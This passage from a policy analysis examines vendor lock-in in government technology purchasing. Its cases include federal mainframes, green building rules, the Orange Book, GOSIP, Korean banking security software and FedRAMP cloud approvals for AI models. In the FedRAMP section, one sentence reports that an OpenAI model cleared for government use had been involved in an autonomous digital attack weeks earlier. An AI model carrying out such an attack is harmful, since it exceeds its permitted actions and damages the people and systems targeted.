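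An incumbent can exploit a captive buyer by lowering quality as well as by raising the price, and lower quality matters more for safety norms. Even if the contract caps the second price at 100, the buyer will accept service worth up to 60 less than the rival's rather than switch. The incumbent could use that margin to share fewer test results or give less notice when it changes the model.

The same margin protects any term that nobody negotiated at the start. If the contract doesn't require testing after award, the incumbent can charge an agency that later wants tests up to 60 for them. Competition for the first contract may have lowered its price enough to offset some of that charge, but the lower price doesn't compensate people harmed by a badly tested system.

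The model does not provide an estimate of switching costs for AI. It also assumes that the incumbent has all the bargaining power in the second period, which overstates the incumbent's position against a government that can end contracts for its own convenience and offer much larger ones elsewhere.

### Incumbents in federal computer purchases

Shane Greenstein looked for these effects in federal purchases of mainframes, the large computers that handled much of the government's data processing. His 1990 working paper was titled *Did Installed Base Give an Incumbent Any (Measurable) Advantages*, and the RAND Journal of Economics published a revised version in 1993. Greenstein reconstructed purchases from federal equipment inventories covering 1972 to 1983. His samples contained 559 to 613 purchases, depending on how he classified machines from two makers that had left the industry. He included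 only offices that had systems from at most one vendor before the purchase. He then used a statistical model to estimate which of five large vendors each office would choose, given what it already owned and what kind of system it wanted.

If a vendor had already sold an office a mainframe system, its odds of winning the office's next purchase were about 5.6 times as high, on top of any advantage from having sold the office other equipment. If five vendors would otherwise each have had a 20 percent chance, that factor alone would raise the incumbent's chance to about 58 percent.

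Having any of a vendor's systems predicted an office's repeat purchases much better than how much the office had invested with that vendor. This would make sense if most switching costs were one-time costs, such as training staff and setting up an operating system. If so, a small AI pilot might give a supplier much of the advantage that a large contract would.

IBM was the exception. Among offices with a single vendor, 84 percent of Honeywell's customers bought from Honeywell again, but only 56 percent of IBM's stayed with IBM. In surveys of private companies, IBM's figure was about 90 percent. Greenstein found that much of the gap came from IBM's own products, although many people blamed federal oversight because the congressman Jack Brooks had a reputation for delaying IBM purchases. IBM's older 1400 series was hard to upgrade to the newer 360 and 370 machines. IBM's odds of winning a purchase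 were about ten times higher at offices that already had a 360 or 370 than at offices with only older IBM systems, where being the incumbent gave it practically no advantage.

Compatibility therefore seems to have mattered more than the supplier's name. Similarly, an incumbent AI supplier has an advantage if an agency's data, connections to other software and staff instructions work with the incumbent's next model but not with a rival's. Most of that advantage should disappear if they work equally well with both.

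Greenstein acknowledged that he could not identify lock-in itself. An office might have bought Honeywell again because switching was expensive, it was happy with Honeywell, or Honeywell suited its work. His records also left out offices that wanted a new system but ended up buying nothing. The study is good evidence that federal buyers tended to stay with their suppliers, but it doesn't show that they wanted to leave. It also measured only which vendors they chose, not the safety terms in their contracts.

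Incumbency may also have affected whether rivals could bid. Greenstein (1995) found in *Sole-Sourcing versus Competitive Bidding* that an agency's long experience with a vendor helped explain whether it held a competition.

When agencies did compare bids, they had to decide whether to count the cost of switching vendors. In the late 1970s, they complained that GSA was ignoring it. *Switching Costs and Bidding Parity in Government Procurement of Computer Systems* (Cabral and Greenstein 1989) found the case for counting it weaker than the agencies thought. In the earlier example, if the government adds the switching cost of 60 to every rival's bid, the incumbent can charge 160 and still win. If the government ignores that cost, the incumbent has to bid close to 100, but the agency will sometimes pay 60 to move to a rival that is only slightly cheaper. Counting every switching cost therefore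 leads to the right decision on the current purchase but weakens competition for later ones.

### Green buildings in California

In *Government Green Procurement Spillovers*, Simcoe and Toffel (2014) used city buildings in California to test whether a government's purchasing rule spreads to private buyers. They studied LEED (Leadership in Energy and Environmental Design), a rating scheme run by the nonprofit US Green Building Council. In the 2000s, some cities began to require that their own new buildings meet a green standard, usually LEED. The rules Simcoe and Toffel studied did not apply to private builders.

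The data covered 735 cities from 2001 to 2008. Because cities with such rules tended to be larger, richer and greener than the rest, Simcoe and Toffel compared 26 of them with 180 cities that had a similar population and a similar share of Toyota Prius cars, a rough sign of environmental attitudes. For each year that a city had its rule, private builders there registered about 2.1 more projects for LEED certification, an increase of 30 percent over the average.

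They then looked at 80 cities that had no rule but bordered a city that did. Private registrations there rose by 0.15 a year, or 12 percent, relative to 291 similar cities. The increase is small, but it helps rule out one alternative explanation, that cities with a green purchasing rule also gave green private projects easier permits. Easier permits would not have helped builders across the border.

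Building professionals seem to have spread the standard from public to private projects. Cities with a rule gained about nine more LEED-accredited architects, contractors and other specialists a year than similar cities without one. Before the rules, builders may have been waiting for trained specialists, while professionals were waiting for enough work to justify the training. City projects gave them that work. Simcoe and Toffel found little sign that the rules worked by making LEED better known or by lowering existing suppliers' prices.

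The closest parallel in AI is testing. If agencies required a particular outside evaluation, more people would learn to carry it out, and private companies could then hire them. But private builders also had a financial reason to want LEED, since certified buildings rented for around 3 to 5 percent more. An AI evaluation would probably need a similar commercial benefit to spread this way. The study gives less reason to expect an "any lawful use" term to spread, because such a term doesn't create a new supply of specialists.

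The result is weaker when the study follows the same cities over time. In cities with a rule, the estimated effect is still positive but no longer statistically significant. The effect in neighboring cities is significant, but professionals there had begun seeking accreditation at a faster rate before the rules took effect. They may have been responding to public discussion of the coming rules, or the increase might have happened anyway. Governments are also unusually large customers for construction, accounting for about a quarter of US spending on maintenance and repair.

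The study also did not establish lock-in. About 90 percent of the purchasing rules specified LEED, although cities could have used the federal Energy Star label instead. Simcoe and Toffel warn that purchasing rules could lock in the government's chosen standard, but they could not tell whether the rules had entrenched LEED or whether public and private builders were already settling on the most popular scheme. They also did not measure whether the additional LEED buildings were better for the environment.

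## 1983 to 2025: Computer security rules that faded and one that persisted

In 1983, the Pentagon took the same approach to computer security that the government had taken to COBOL compilers. It published a standard, had officials test commercial products against it, and expected agencies to buy the ones that passed. The standard, *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, was known as the Orange Book for the color of its cover. It dealt mainly with computers used at once by many people, some of whom lacked clearance to see everything stored on them.

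The Pentagon had first paid for research on secure computers of its own. In 1970, an expert panel concluded that existing technology could not protect classified records on a system open to uncleared users. The Air Force then funded work on new designs, but its main project collapsed in 1976. *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) describes how the strategy then changed, so that computer makers would design their own products and officials would rate the results. The National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's code-making and code-breaking agency, began hosting a center for this work in 1981. Lipner reviewed the standard before publication and later canceled one company's attempt at the top rating, so his account is well informed but not neutral.

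### How the ratings worked

The Orange Book had seven classes. The table gives the main requirement for each and the number of product evaluations completed between 1984 and 1998, from Lipner's figures. Some products are counted more than once because their makers had several versions evaluated.

| Class | Main requirement | Evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| D | None; for products that failed to reach a higher class | Not listed |
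| C1 | Users can protect their files from one another | 1 |
| C2 | Each user logs in individually, and the system records security-related actions | 32 |
| B1 | Data carries labels such as "secret", and the system enforces them | 28 |
| B2 | The design follows a formal security model and deals with hidden ways of leaking data | 6 |
| B3 | The security core is small enough to analyze and test | 5 |
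| A1 | As B3, with mathematical methods to verify the design | 4 |

The biggest step was from C2 to B1. In the C classes, users decided who else could read their files. From B1 upward, the system also checked each file's label against the user's clearance and stopped programs from copying secret data into files that people with lower clearance could read.

Getting a rating was slow. *The Computer Security Evaluation Frequently Answered Questions*, which the National Computer Security Center wrote around 1996, describes the steps. Evaluators first considered whether defense and intelligence agencies were likely to buy the product. They checked its documents, and then about five of them spent seven to ten days reviewing it, usually at the company's offices. If it passed, the full evaluation began, and evaluators studied the hardware and software and ran the company's tests along with their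 own. Senior evaluators reviewed the findings before the product went on a public list.

The center expected the full evaluation to take about a year for classes C2 and B1, and longer for higher classes. Blacker, a set of devices for securing the Pentagon's data network, reached A1 in 1991 after five years of evaluation. The center charged no fee, but companies had to prepare the documents, train the evaluators and take engineers away from other work to answer questions. A company could extend a rating to later versions by having its own analyst review each change and present the results to a government board. Without such an arrangement, a rating could easily end up covering only a version the company no longer sold.

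Companies also found the requirements hard to predict. An early draft of the Orange Book had named IBM's RACF, a security add-on for mainframes, as an example of a C2 product. In 1984 RACF got only a C1, apparently because it did not ensure that new files were free of data left over from deleted ones. IBM's engineers thought doing so would slow the system too much, but a competing product did so and got a C2. The final version of the book contained no examples, so evaluators had to interpret its wording. By the mid-1980s, they were demanding detailed design documents even for C2 and B1, where the standard required very little design documentation. Companies hired people to write documents that their own engineers did not use.

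### Few buyers for the higher classes

The NSA's evaluators expected companies to start at C2 and work their way up as demand grew, and they called B1 "training wheels". But by 1990, only two general-purpose operating systems had reached B2 or above. One was Honeywell's SCOMP, the first product to earn an A1. Its original version sold fewer than 30 copies and never broke even. IBM built a B2 operating system for personal computers, then gave it to a security firm instead of continuing to market it. Digital Equipment got a system designed for A1 as far as customer trials but canceled it in 1990 because it did not expect enough sales.

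Agencies often asked for strong security in their solicitations and later waived the requirement. Products with high security ratings cost more, were usually out of date by the time they reached the market, and could be hard to use. In a Navy experiment with military email, a system built on the standard security model for classified data was almost unusable.

Private companies had even less reason to buy them. The National Research Council's *Computers at Risk* (1991) criticized the Orange Book for focusing on keeping data secret and paying too little attention to unauthorized changes, which mattered more to banks. It also noted that vendors got no credit for security features beyond those the Orange Book listed.

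In 1987, a federal committee required agencies that handled national security information to use C2 systems. The NSA's slogan was "C2 by '92". Companies completed 20 evaluations at all levels through 1990 and another 56 over the next eight years. Most big suppliers put their standard operating systems through C2 evaluation, so agencies could comply by buying what they would probably have bought anyway. Individual logins, file permissions and activity records are now common, but Lipner considers it an open question whether companies would have added them without the program.

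The 1964 car standards had worked much as C2 did, by requiring features that manufacturers could already supply. The classes above C2 required products that had no private market, and federal demand was too small to create one.

A C2 rating could also mean little in practice, because an agency could buy a rated product and then use it in a way the evaluators had never tested. Schaefer, who contributed to the Orange Book, acknowledges in the retrospective *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?* that the book's classes were explicitly for standalone computers. As late as 1996, the C2 rating for Microsoft's Windows NT applied only to a machine with no network connection and with its floppy drives disabled.

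### The Common Criteria

The NSA's program was open only to US companies, so other countries set up their own. Companies that sold in the United States and Europe then had to pay for two sets of evaluations. The *Information Technology Security Workshop Proceedings* records that by 1993 the United States had decided to write a joint standard with Canada and several European countries. The resulting standard, the Common Criteria, replaced the Orange Book under an agreement that Lipner dates to 1999. By 2015, 17 countries were evaluating products under it and nine others accepted the results.

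The new standard largely separated what a product did from how thoroughly evaluators had checked it. The Orange Book had combined the two, so a device with few functions could not get a high rating, however carefully its maker had verified it.

Much of the old method survived at first. Companies still had to produce extensive design documentation, and evaluators issued frequent interpretations. By the late 1990s, independent researchers were finding flaws in commercial products and showing that evaluated products held up no better under attack. By 2005, some member countries were questioning the process. In 2014, the US program concluded that broad evaluations of operating systems did not improve security enough to justify their cost, and limited itself to testing specific features.

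The Orange Book is a poor example of lock-in, because agencies could buy a different operating system next time without losing anything that depended on the rating. The evaluation regime is a better candidate, since it lasted about nine years after officials began to doubt it. But international programs change slowly even when switching is easy, and Lipner does not show that switching costs caused the delay.

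### The network standard that agencies bought and did not use

The government's attempt to choose a standard for computer networks failed faster. In the 1980s, two sets of protocols, the rules computers follow to exchange data, were competing. International standards bodies were developing Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), which most governments favored. TCP/IP came out of Pentagon-funded research. By 1987 it was already running on the Pentagon's ARPANET and on two networks funded by the National Science Foundation, according to the Internet Hall of Fame's *Untold Internet* (2015).

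The US government chose OSI anyway. It adopted a set of OSI protocols called GOSIP in February 1989 and began enforcing the standard in August 1990, according to *GOSIP overview*, a technical report in the Department of Energy's collection. Agencies had to specify GOSIP when they bought network products with functions equivalent to those GOSIP covered. *FIPS PUB 146-1*, a later version of the rule from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists among its aims giving agencies more suppliers to choose from and encouraging companies to develop OSI products.

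Agencies had to buy OSI products but did not have to use them. According to a history of the mandate quoted in *GOSIP & compliance* (Purvy, 2022), many network administrators noticed this and kept running TCP/IP, which they knew better and could get more easily. Tech Monitor, a trade publication, reported in 1994 that most of the OSI technology agencies had bought under the rule was still in its wrapping. It cited unnamed observers and gave no count, so the report is better evidence of GOSIP's reputation than of actual use.

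Early that year, a federal panel had recommended that agencies choose protocols based on technical merit, the market, and their status as standards. NIST's *Profiles for Open Systems Internetworking Technologies* dropped the requirement in May 1995, less than five years after enforcement began.

The best explanation is that TCP/IP already had too many users to displace. Chiappa (2013), an internet engineer commenting on a magazine history of the contest, argues in *OSI* that TCP/IP's head start was decisive because a network becomes more useful as more people join it. That fits Arthur's model, and GOSIP offered administrators no subsidy for switching. The government had also helped create TCP/IP's lead by paying for the early networks, and its later purchasing rule was too weak to reverse that lead.

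### How South Korea came to depend on one browser

South Korea's rules for online banking have lasted much longer. They were legal mandates on private companies and their customers, not terms of a government purchase, so they are only an indirect guide to what procurement can do. But they provide unusually clear evidence of what happens when a government withdraws a technical requirement.

In the 1990s, the South Korean government developed its own cipher, SEED, to promote Korean research and protect domestic industry, and required public bodies and financial companies to use it. A 1999 law then gave electronic signatures the same legal force as handwritten ones if they used a certificate from a government-approved authority. By 2002, customers needed one of these certificates for many online services, including banking and shopping.

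The certificates were files on the customer's hard disk, and browsers normally prevent websites from reading such files. Banks therefore had customers install plug-ins, small programs that extend what a browser can do. The plug-ins used ActiveX, a Microsoft technology that worked in Internet Explorer. Most Koreans already used that browser, and now they needed it for banking.

The government added to the requirements after a hacker recorded a customer's password and stole money from a bank account in 2005. From 2006, financial companies had to require customers to install security programs, including software to block keystroke recording. Security firms built these programs on ActiveX too, because banks already used it.

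In 2015, the government dropped the legal requirements for banks to use the certificates and make customers install security programs. The certificate rule had shut out foreigners who could not get a certificate, and Microsoft was replacing Internet Explorer with a browser that did not support ActiveX. In December 2020, the government ended the approved certificates' special legal status, which let private alternatives compete on equal terms.

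Most banks kept requiring the software. Security firms rebuilt it as ordinary programs that run in the background and communicate with the bank's website through the browser. Customers could now choose a different browser, but they still had to install the programs.

### What researchers found in the Korean software

Yun, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Too Much of a Good Thing*, examined seven programs that South Korea's main banks required. They tested how the programs responded to web pages, took apart the code where they could, and sent some programs large numbers of malformed inputs to make them fail. They found 19 flaws.

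Several flaws came from the programs' basic design. One type of program, meant to stop keystroke recording, encrypts what a customer types and passes it to the bank's web page. Because the page controls the encryption, a malicious page could turn it off or choose the key, then record what the customer typed in other programs. In another product, a malicious page could place harmful software on the computer and run it.

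The programs also weakened how browsers check whether a website is genuine. Each installed its own master certificate, and five of the seven left it behind when the customer removed the program. Yun and colleagues extracted the secret key for one of these certificates and used it to create a fake certificate for google.com. Any computer where that program had ever been installed would accept the fake unless someone had deleted the master certificate by hand.

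North Korean hackers had exploited flaws in this kind of software, and Korean police linked them to attacks on 61 institutions in 2023.

The researchers also surveyed 400 people, matched by age and gender to South Korea's internet users. Of the 378 who used online banking, 97 percent had installed the software and the rest were unsure. About 59 percent of all respondents did not understand what it did. Slightly more than half said they would not use it if it were optional, although 44 percent rated it somewhat or very helpful.

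A separate check of 48 computers found an average of nine such programs per computer, with 24 on one. More than half had versions from 2022 or earlier. The owners were volunteers, nearly all in their twenties, so these figures represent the whole country less well than the survey does.

Wladimir Palant, an independent security researcher, had reached similar conclusions two years earlier. In *TouchEn nxKey* (2023), he reports that the browser extension for one required program had more than 10 million users and an average rating of 1.3 out of 5. In *South Korea's banking security* (2023), he also questions whether the software can do its job. One antivirus program starts only when the customer opens a banking site, but computers usually pick up harmful software elsewhere.

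### Why banks kept the software

When Yun and colleagues checked the 17 main banks, 11 still did not let customers log in without the security software. *In South Korea, mandatory financial security software becomes a backdoor*, a statement from KAIST, where several of the researchers work, calls the software "government-mandated". But by then the requirement came from the banks, not the law.

There is good evidence that switching was hard. The makers of the keystroke programs admitted that the encryption design was flawed but said they could not remove it because existing services relied on it. A proper fix meant changing the program on every customer's computer and the code on every bank's website. Banks were reluctant to alter websites that worked, so the makers restricted which sites could use the feature and left the design in place. Banks and other institutions also distributed the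 software themselves and updated it at different speeds. One insurance company was still offering a February 2019 version of a product when a public service was offering the August 2023 version.

The Korean case comes closer to meeting all three conditions for lock-in than anything in the US history so far. On the first condition, the government had some alternatives in 1999, when browsers lacked some of the security features banks needed, and more in 2006, when it chose to require additional software. The second condition clearly holds because banks had built their websites around the programs.

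The third condition depends on whose preference counts. The government wanted to move away from ActiveX, yet some public websites still used it years later, which is strong evidence of lock-in for those agencies. It is less clear that the banks wanted to drop it. They may have believed the software reduced fraud, or feared criticism if they removed it and a theft followed. The researchers surveyed customers but did not ask the banks.

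The Korean rules differed from the two American ones in who wanted the products, how many people had to install them, and who would have had to pay to switch away from them.

| | Orange Book | GOSIP | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Private demand** | Some for C2 features, very little for higher classes | Weak, because TCP/IP had more users | Created by law, since every online bank needed the software |
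| **Who had to install something** | Agencies handling national security information, which mostly got C2 with their operating systems | Nobody; agencies only had to buy | Nearly everyone who banked online |
| **Cost of leaving** | Low for agencies; companies saved money by stopping evaluations | The price of unused products | High for banks and security firms, which had to change websites and programs together |

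The cost of replacement probably explains most of the difference. Widespread installation alone would not have kept the software in place, because many customers disliked it and could have deleted it if their banks had let them. But much of the burden of keeping it fell on customers, who put up with cluttered computers and security risks, while the banks would have had to pay to replace it, even after the law was repealed. When the US government dropped GOSIP, by contrast, most agencies had nothing to replace.

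Three cases are too few to settle the matter, especially since the Korean rules also had the force of law and were in place for longer than GOSIP. They do suggest that AI purchasing terms would be hardest to reverse once they are built into suppliers' products. An agency can delete an "any lawful use" term from its next contract without changing any software. But if it requires a particular monitoring tool or login system, and hundreds of suppliers design their products around it, dropping the requirement may have little effect for years.

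## 2011 to 2026: Cloud contracts and security approval after adoption

In 2011, the Obama administration told federal agencies to use cloud services whenever they could find a secure, reliable and cost-effective one. It set up FedRAMP to check the security of these services. Until then, each agency had done its own checks, sometimes interpreting the same federal requirements differently. The plan, according to a 2026 ProPublica investigation, was to "do once, use many times", so that one review could serve the whole government.

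### What FedRAMP checks

FedRAMP (2026) requires a supplier applying for approval to submit a description of the service, evidence of how it meets each security requirement, and an example of the reports the supplier will file after approval. For all but the lowest of the four classes, A to D, an independent assessor must have examined the service within the previous three months. The supplier hires and pays the assessor. Most of the requirements are ordinary computer security, such as who can log in, what the system records, how it restricts network traffic and how the supplier responds to a break-in. An AI service can meet them without anyone checking whether its model gives accurate answers or refuses dangerous requests.

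Each agency still has to sign its own authorization before using an approved service. But under FedRAMP's draft rules for agencies (2026), they are to base that decision on the existing package and may not add security requirements unless the agency head or a delegate finds a demonstrable need. Agencies therefore have to justify extra checks but not acceptance of the package, which makes the first approval the default for other agencies. In 2026 the program renamed its authorizations "certifications". According to FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026*, far too many people had believed that an authorization meant the whole government had accepted the risk.

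### How a model inherits approval

FedRAMP approves cloud services, and an AI model alone is not a cloud service. Anthropic's *Public sector FAQs* describes models as software components that customers run inside an already approved environment. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock models get FedRAMP High and DoD IL-4/5 approval* (2025) announced that agencies could use two Claude models and two of Meta's Llama models this way, at FedRAMP's High level, through Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models. OpenAI's GPT models joined them in June 2026, according to AWS's *OpenAI GPT, OpenAI GPT OSS, and NVIDIA Nemotron models on Amazon Bedrock* (2026).

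OpenAI took much longer to get approval independently. In January 2025 it released ChatGPT Gov, which agencies could run in their own accounts on Microsoft's cloud. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Gov* lists faster internal authorization as an expected benefit. ExecutiveGov (2025) reported at the time that the company was still seeking FedRAMP approval for ChatGPT Enterprise, the version it hosts itself. OpenAI (2026) announced that approval at the Moderate level fifteen months later, on April 27, 2026. For work that needs the High level, agencies can use OpenAI's models on Amazon's government cloud.

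Anthropic is in a similar position. Its Claude for Government product has High approval, but its ordinary programming interface does not, and Anthropic's *Claude for government* directs agencies that need an approved interface to Amazon's or Google's cloud. Amazon, Google and Microsoft can therefore gain from federal AI use no matter which company makes the best model. The arrangement makes it easier for an agency to change models within one cloud and gives it another reason to stay there.

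A new model can also reach agencies under an older approval. In August 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models became available for government use through ChatGPT Enterprise, which already had FedRAMP authorization. *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* (Kelley, 2026) reports that one of these models had been involved in carrying out an autonomous digital attack weeks earlier. Suppliers must now file quarterly reports and give notice of significant changes, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026). Such a notice gives agencies a reason to review the service again without testing the new model itself.

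New suppliers now have an easier route to FedRAMP authorization. The traditional route requires an agency to authorize the service first, which is hard to arrange for a company with no federal customers. The newer route, called 20x, doesn't require an agency sponsor and relies more on automated checks. By November 2026, Perplexity had become the first company to get a Class C certification, roughly the old Moderate level, under the full 20x rules. Will (2026), in *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification*, also reports that nearly 100 products had begun the process, including some from Anthropic. This is good evidence that FedRAMP is less of a barrier to newcomers than it was, though they still have to displace whatever an agency already uses.

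### Microsoft's free security upgrades

In August 2021, after a series of cyberattacks on the government, President Biden asked the heads of large technology companies for help. Microsoft pledged $150 million in technical services. It also gave agencies up to a year of free access to the advanced security tools in its G5 license, which retailed for nearly 60 percent more than the G3 license many federal employees used. ProPublica reconstructed the deals in 2024, partly from interviews with eight former Microsoft employees who had worked on them.

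Agencies had resisted the G5 for years because of its price and because they already used other companies' products for some of the same jobs. Free access alone might not have persuaded them, since fewer agencies than Microsoft wanted had accepted a one-year free trial of a single auditing tool earlier in 2021. This time the company sent consultants to install the products and train staff. Former salespeople said the aim was to make the upgrades hard to give up, and three of them said a vice president had asked for forecasts of which customers would be paying when the offer ended.

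According to former salespeople, every Defense Department customer that accepted the offer, including all the military branches, paid for the G5 when its agreement came up for renewal in 2022 or 2023. Many civilian agencies did too. At retail prices, an agency that had paid $100 for a G3 license would now pay almost $160, though large departments may have negotiated a lower price. Farrell and Klemperer's two-period model would predict a free first period followed by a higher price, but here the supplier also paid much of the buyer's cost of adopting the product.

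Microsoft's salespeople also advised agencies to save money by dropping rival security products that the G5 made redundant. Karan Sondhi, a former Microsoft salesperson, said a typical upgrade could displace six vendors or more. He now works for Trellix, a competitor that says it lost federal business, so he is not a neutral source. But if he is right, an agency that left Microsoft would have to buy and install several products again.

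Steve Faehl, who leads security for Microsoft's federal business, answered that the company was responding to an urgent request from the administration. He said agencies were free to use other vendors and kept the upgrades because they performed well. The Defense Department said it had tested several vendors' products but declined to say which. The White House said agencies had made the decisions themselves.

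The salespeople's accounts are good evidence that Microsoft expected agencies to find leaving expensive. They are weaker evidence that agencies were locked in, because ProPublica did not document an agency that wanted to return to its old products but couldn't. John Sherman, then the Defense Department's chief information officer, defended the choice by saying that officials knew the product worked.

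### The government cloud that spread during its review

The clearest case of approval following adoption is GCC High, a version of Microsoft's office and email services for sensitive government data. The Justice Department reviewed it, approved it for its own use in early 2020 and soon deployed it across the department. FedRAMP received the product for central review that April, and other agencies could use it while the review continued.

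FedRAMP's reviewers wanted diagrams of how data moved between servers and where the system encrypted it. They agreed to start with just one service, the email platform Exchange Online. Former reviewers told ProPublica that Amazon and Google routinely supplied this kind of detail. Microsoft sent a paper on its encryption strategy that did not show where data was encrypted and decrypted along the route. One former reviewer said that Coalfire and Kratos, the assessment firms Microsoft had hired, privately admitted that they could not get the information they needed either. Kratos denied that it would ever approve a product it could not fully vet, and said Microsoft had submitted all the required diagrams.

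In October 2023, FedRAMP's interim director, Brian Conrad, ended the review and told Microsoft it would have to start over. His staff had spent 480 hours on it and held 18 technical sessions with the company. That summer, Chinese hackers had stolen email from senior officials through GCC, the cheaper version of the product, and Conrad believed the White House would support him if he was firm.

By then, so many customers depended on GCC High that the refusal did not settle the matter. At a meeting in December, the Justice Department's chief information officer, Melinda Rogers, took Microsoft's side and criticized FedRAMP's work. Military contractors had also bought the product, and some worried that using it without FedRAMP approval broke Pentagon rules.

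A new director restarted the review in 2024. The new team put aside the argument over diagrams and examined two of the product's many services. In its summary, the team reported "a lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture" but said FedRAMP should approve GCC High anyway because refusal "would impact multiple agencies that are already using" it. FedRAMP authorized the product on December 26, 2024, with conditions for further oversight and a cover report warning agencies about unknown risks.

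Microsoft said it had provided "comprehensive documentation" throughout and had never received the team's criticism. John Bergin, who represented the company in the talks, blamed FedRAMP for asking for drawings without setting a standard for them. His complaint is fair for the early requests, but FedRAMP later gave Microsoft a template, and Microsoft's rivals had apparently managed without one. The Justice Department declined to answer ProPublica's questions. GSA, which houses FedRAMP, did not answer questions about GCC High but said the program had strengthened its governance since 2020. Microsoft, which hired Rogers in 2025, said that she stood by her department's evaluation and that her hiring had no connection to it.

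Much of this account comes from former officials who spoke anonymously, but ProPublica read the stated reason for the approval in FedRAMP's own summary. That makes GCC High better evidence of lock-in than the free upgrades. FedRAMP could have refused approval in 2020 with little disruption to agencies. Their use of the product then made refusal disruptive, and by 2024 FedRAMP was approving a service that its own reviewers did not trust. This dependence constrained FedRAMP more than it constrained the Justice Department, which never wanted to stop using the product.

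### The Navy's custom system

In 2025 the Naval Sea Systems Command (NAVSEA), which builds and maintains the Navy's ships, wanted to place a cloud order with Microsoft without competition, which required a written justification. NAVSEA's *Justification & Approval for Federal Acquisition Regulation Subpart 16.5 Acquisitions* describes a system that served 15 Navy groups and handled weapons-test data, ship-readiness reports and wargames. The system ran entirely on Microsoft's own tools for databases, encryption keys, monitoring and networking. NAVSEA wrote that to move it to another company's cloud, the government would have to "re-engineer the solution from the ground up".

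NAVSEA estimated that moving to a replacement system would take at least 36 months. In the meantime, staff would need to keep the old system running and get new security approvals for the replacement. The cost of moving is redacted in the published justification, but GAO's *G2 Ops, Inc* (2026), a ruling on a protest against the order, gives it as $80 million. The order was worth $64.6 million for up to three years, so over that period moving would have cost more than staying even if the new supplier had charged nothing.

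NAVSEA had a reason to choose a high estimate, since it was arguing against holding a competition. GAO did not have to decide whether the estimate was right. The protester, G2 Ops, a small company that had been running the system, mainly claimed that federal rules on small-business research entitled it to the new work. GAO rejected that claim, and G2 Ops took the dispute to court, according to Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft's Cloud Award Violates Research Program, Suit Says* (2026).

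NAVSEA's position has some outside support. Amazon, Google and Oracle, the other three suppliers on the Pentagon's cloud contract, all told NAVSEA that they could not support the full system in its current configuration or in the time available. But that configuration consisted of Microsoft products, so asking about it almost guaranteed that answer.

Microsoft also had some control over who could work on the system. G2 Ops told GAO that Microsoft had refused to renew G2 Ops's license to resell its Azure cloud. Microsoft joined the case and argued that G2 Ops had no right to protest without that license. GAO disagreed, noting that G2 Ops said it could get a license from another reseller.

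*The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) uses the Navy's dependence on one vendor as an example of the military having little freedom to pursue better platforms. The justification supports the claim that the Navy had little freedom, but it contains no sign that NAVSEA thought another cloud was better, so the case does not fully meet the test for lock-in. NAVSEA did want a different design, and said future work would rely on open "containers" (packages that hold a program and everything it needs to run) so that it could move work between clouds more easily.

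A second supplier alone would not have solved the problem. NAVSEA was also the customer for a $76 million Amazon order awarded without competition, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon, Microsoft Cloud Services Orders Withstand G2's Protests* (2026).

### Licenses that make moving expensive

The Navy's switching cost came mostly from engineering, but a supplier can also create one through its license terms. GAO's *Cloud Computing* (2024) examined 11 cloud projects at six randomly selected agencies, drawing on interviews with agency officials. Five of the six agencies had run into restrictive licenses. Three had to rebuy licenses they already owned to use the software in the cloud, and two paid extra to run a vendor's software on another company's cloud. Three said vendors had required or encouraged them to use the vendor's own cloud. At one agency, a contractor that had moved data into a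 vendor's cloud demanded payment at the end of the contract before the agency could regain ownership of the data.

Six agencies are too few to establish how common these terms are across the government. The findings still matter because an agency can avoid this kind of switching cost by refusing the term before it signs, which is far cheaper than it is for the Navy to rebuild a system. GAO found that none of the six had complete guidance on identifying and limiting such terms, or had fully assigned responsibility for doing so. Five agreed with its recommendations and the Justice Department did not. GAO had found similar gaps at the Defense Department in 2023, and the department had not closed them by July 2024.

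### When use comes before evaluation

If a reviewer doubts a service that no agency uses yet and refuses it, the supplier loses a sale and agencies lose whatever benefit they expected. Once agencies run their email or weapons data on the service, refusal could force them into a long and expensive move. Officials who chose the service now share the supplier's interest in approval. Rogers did, because without FedRAMP's authorization she could have been blamed alone if hackers broke in. Refusal would also disrupt agencies' work immediately and obviously, while a weak approval might never lead to harm.

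FedRAMP kept its written standard but applied it less strictly to GCC High. The program's stated purpose changed afterwards. In 2024, the White House wanted FedRAMP to be able to analyze and validate suppliers' security claims. By 2026, GSA was telling ProPublica that FedRAMP's role was "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough" but to give agencies the information to decide. GCC High alone can't explain that change, because the Trump administration had also cut FedRAMP to about two dozen employees and a $10 million budget, and the program was concentrating on faster approvals. It had begun hiring security engineers again by May 2026, according to FedRAMP's *Public Preview of the Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026).

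The approval is defensible. FedRAMP's refusal in 2023 did not remove GCC High from any agency, as far as is publicly known, and approving it with conditions at least gave FedRAMP some continuing oversight. But it also meant that Microsoft no longer needed to produce the diagrams to get approval.

If agencies' dependence on a product makes it hard for evaluators to refuse approval, evaluators should find it easier to hold out when agencies have another option. The few available cases fit this pattern. OpenAI spent at least fifteen months without FedRAMP approval for ChatGPT Enterprise, but agencies could use its models through Microsoft's cloud in the meantime. Anthropic's standard API remained unapproved while Amazon and Google offered the same models. IBM's RACF, which got a low Orange Book rating, also had a higher-rated competitor. But OpenAI may just have been waiting in FedRAMP's long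 queue, so its delay is weak evidence of how reviewers treat a product they distrust.

Some of the evidence also suggests a simpler explanation, that FedRAMP approved incomplete applications even without pressure from agencies that already relied on the products. Around 2020, GAO found that agencies' own security reviews were sometimes poor, and FedRAMP approved many of the resulting packages although they lacked details. This supports the simpler explanation if those products had few users. But FedRAMP became stricter just as GCC High arrived, so its later retreat is stronger evidence that pressure from agencies mattered. A better test would compare products with equally weak documentation but very different numbers of government users.

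ChatGPT and Google's Gemini got their 20x certifications during a pilot, before FedRAMP had finished the rules. Will quotes the program as saying that such products "have already seen wide-scale usage across government", although it lacks the data to measure how much. From January 1, 2027, suppliers must meet the full rules to keep a 20x certification, with a grace period until their next independent assessment. If an assessor then finds a serious gap in a chatbot that agencies use every day, FedRAMP will face much the same choice it did with GCC High.

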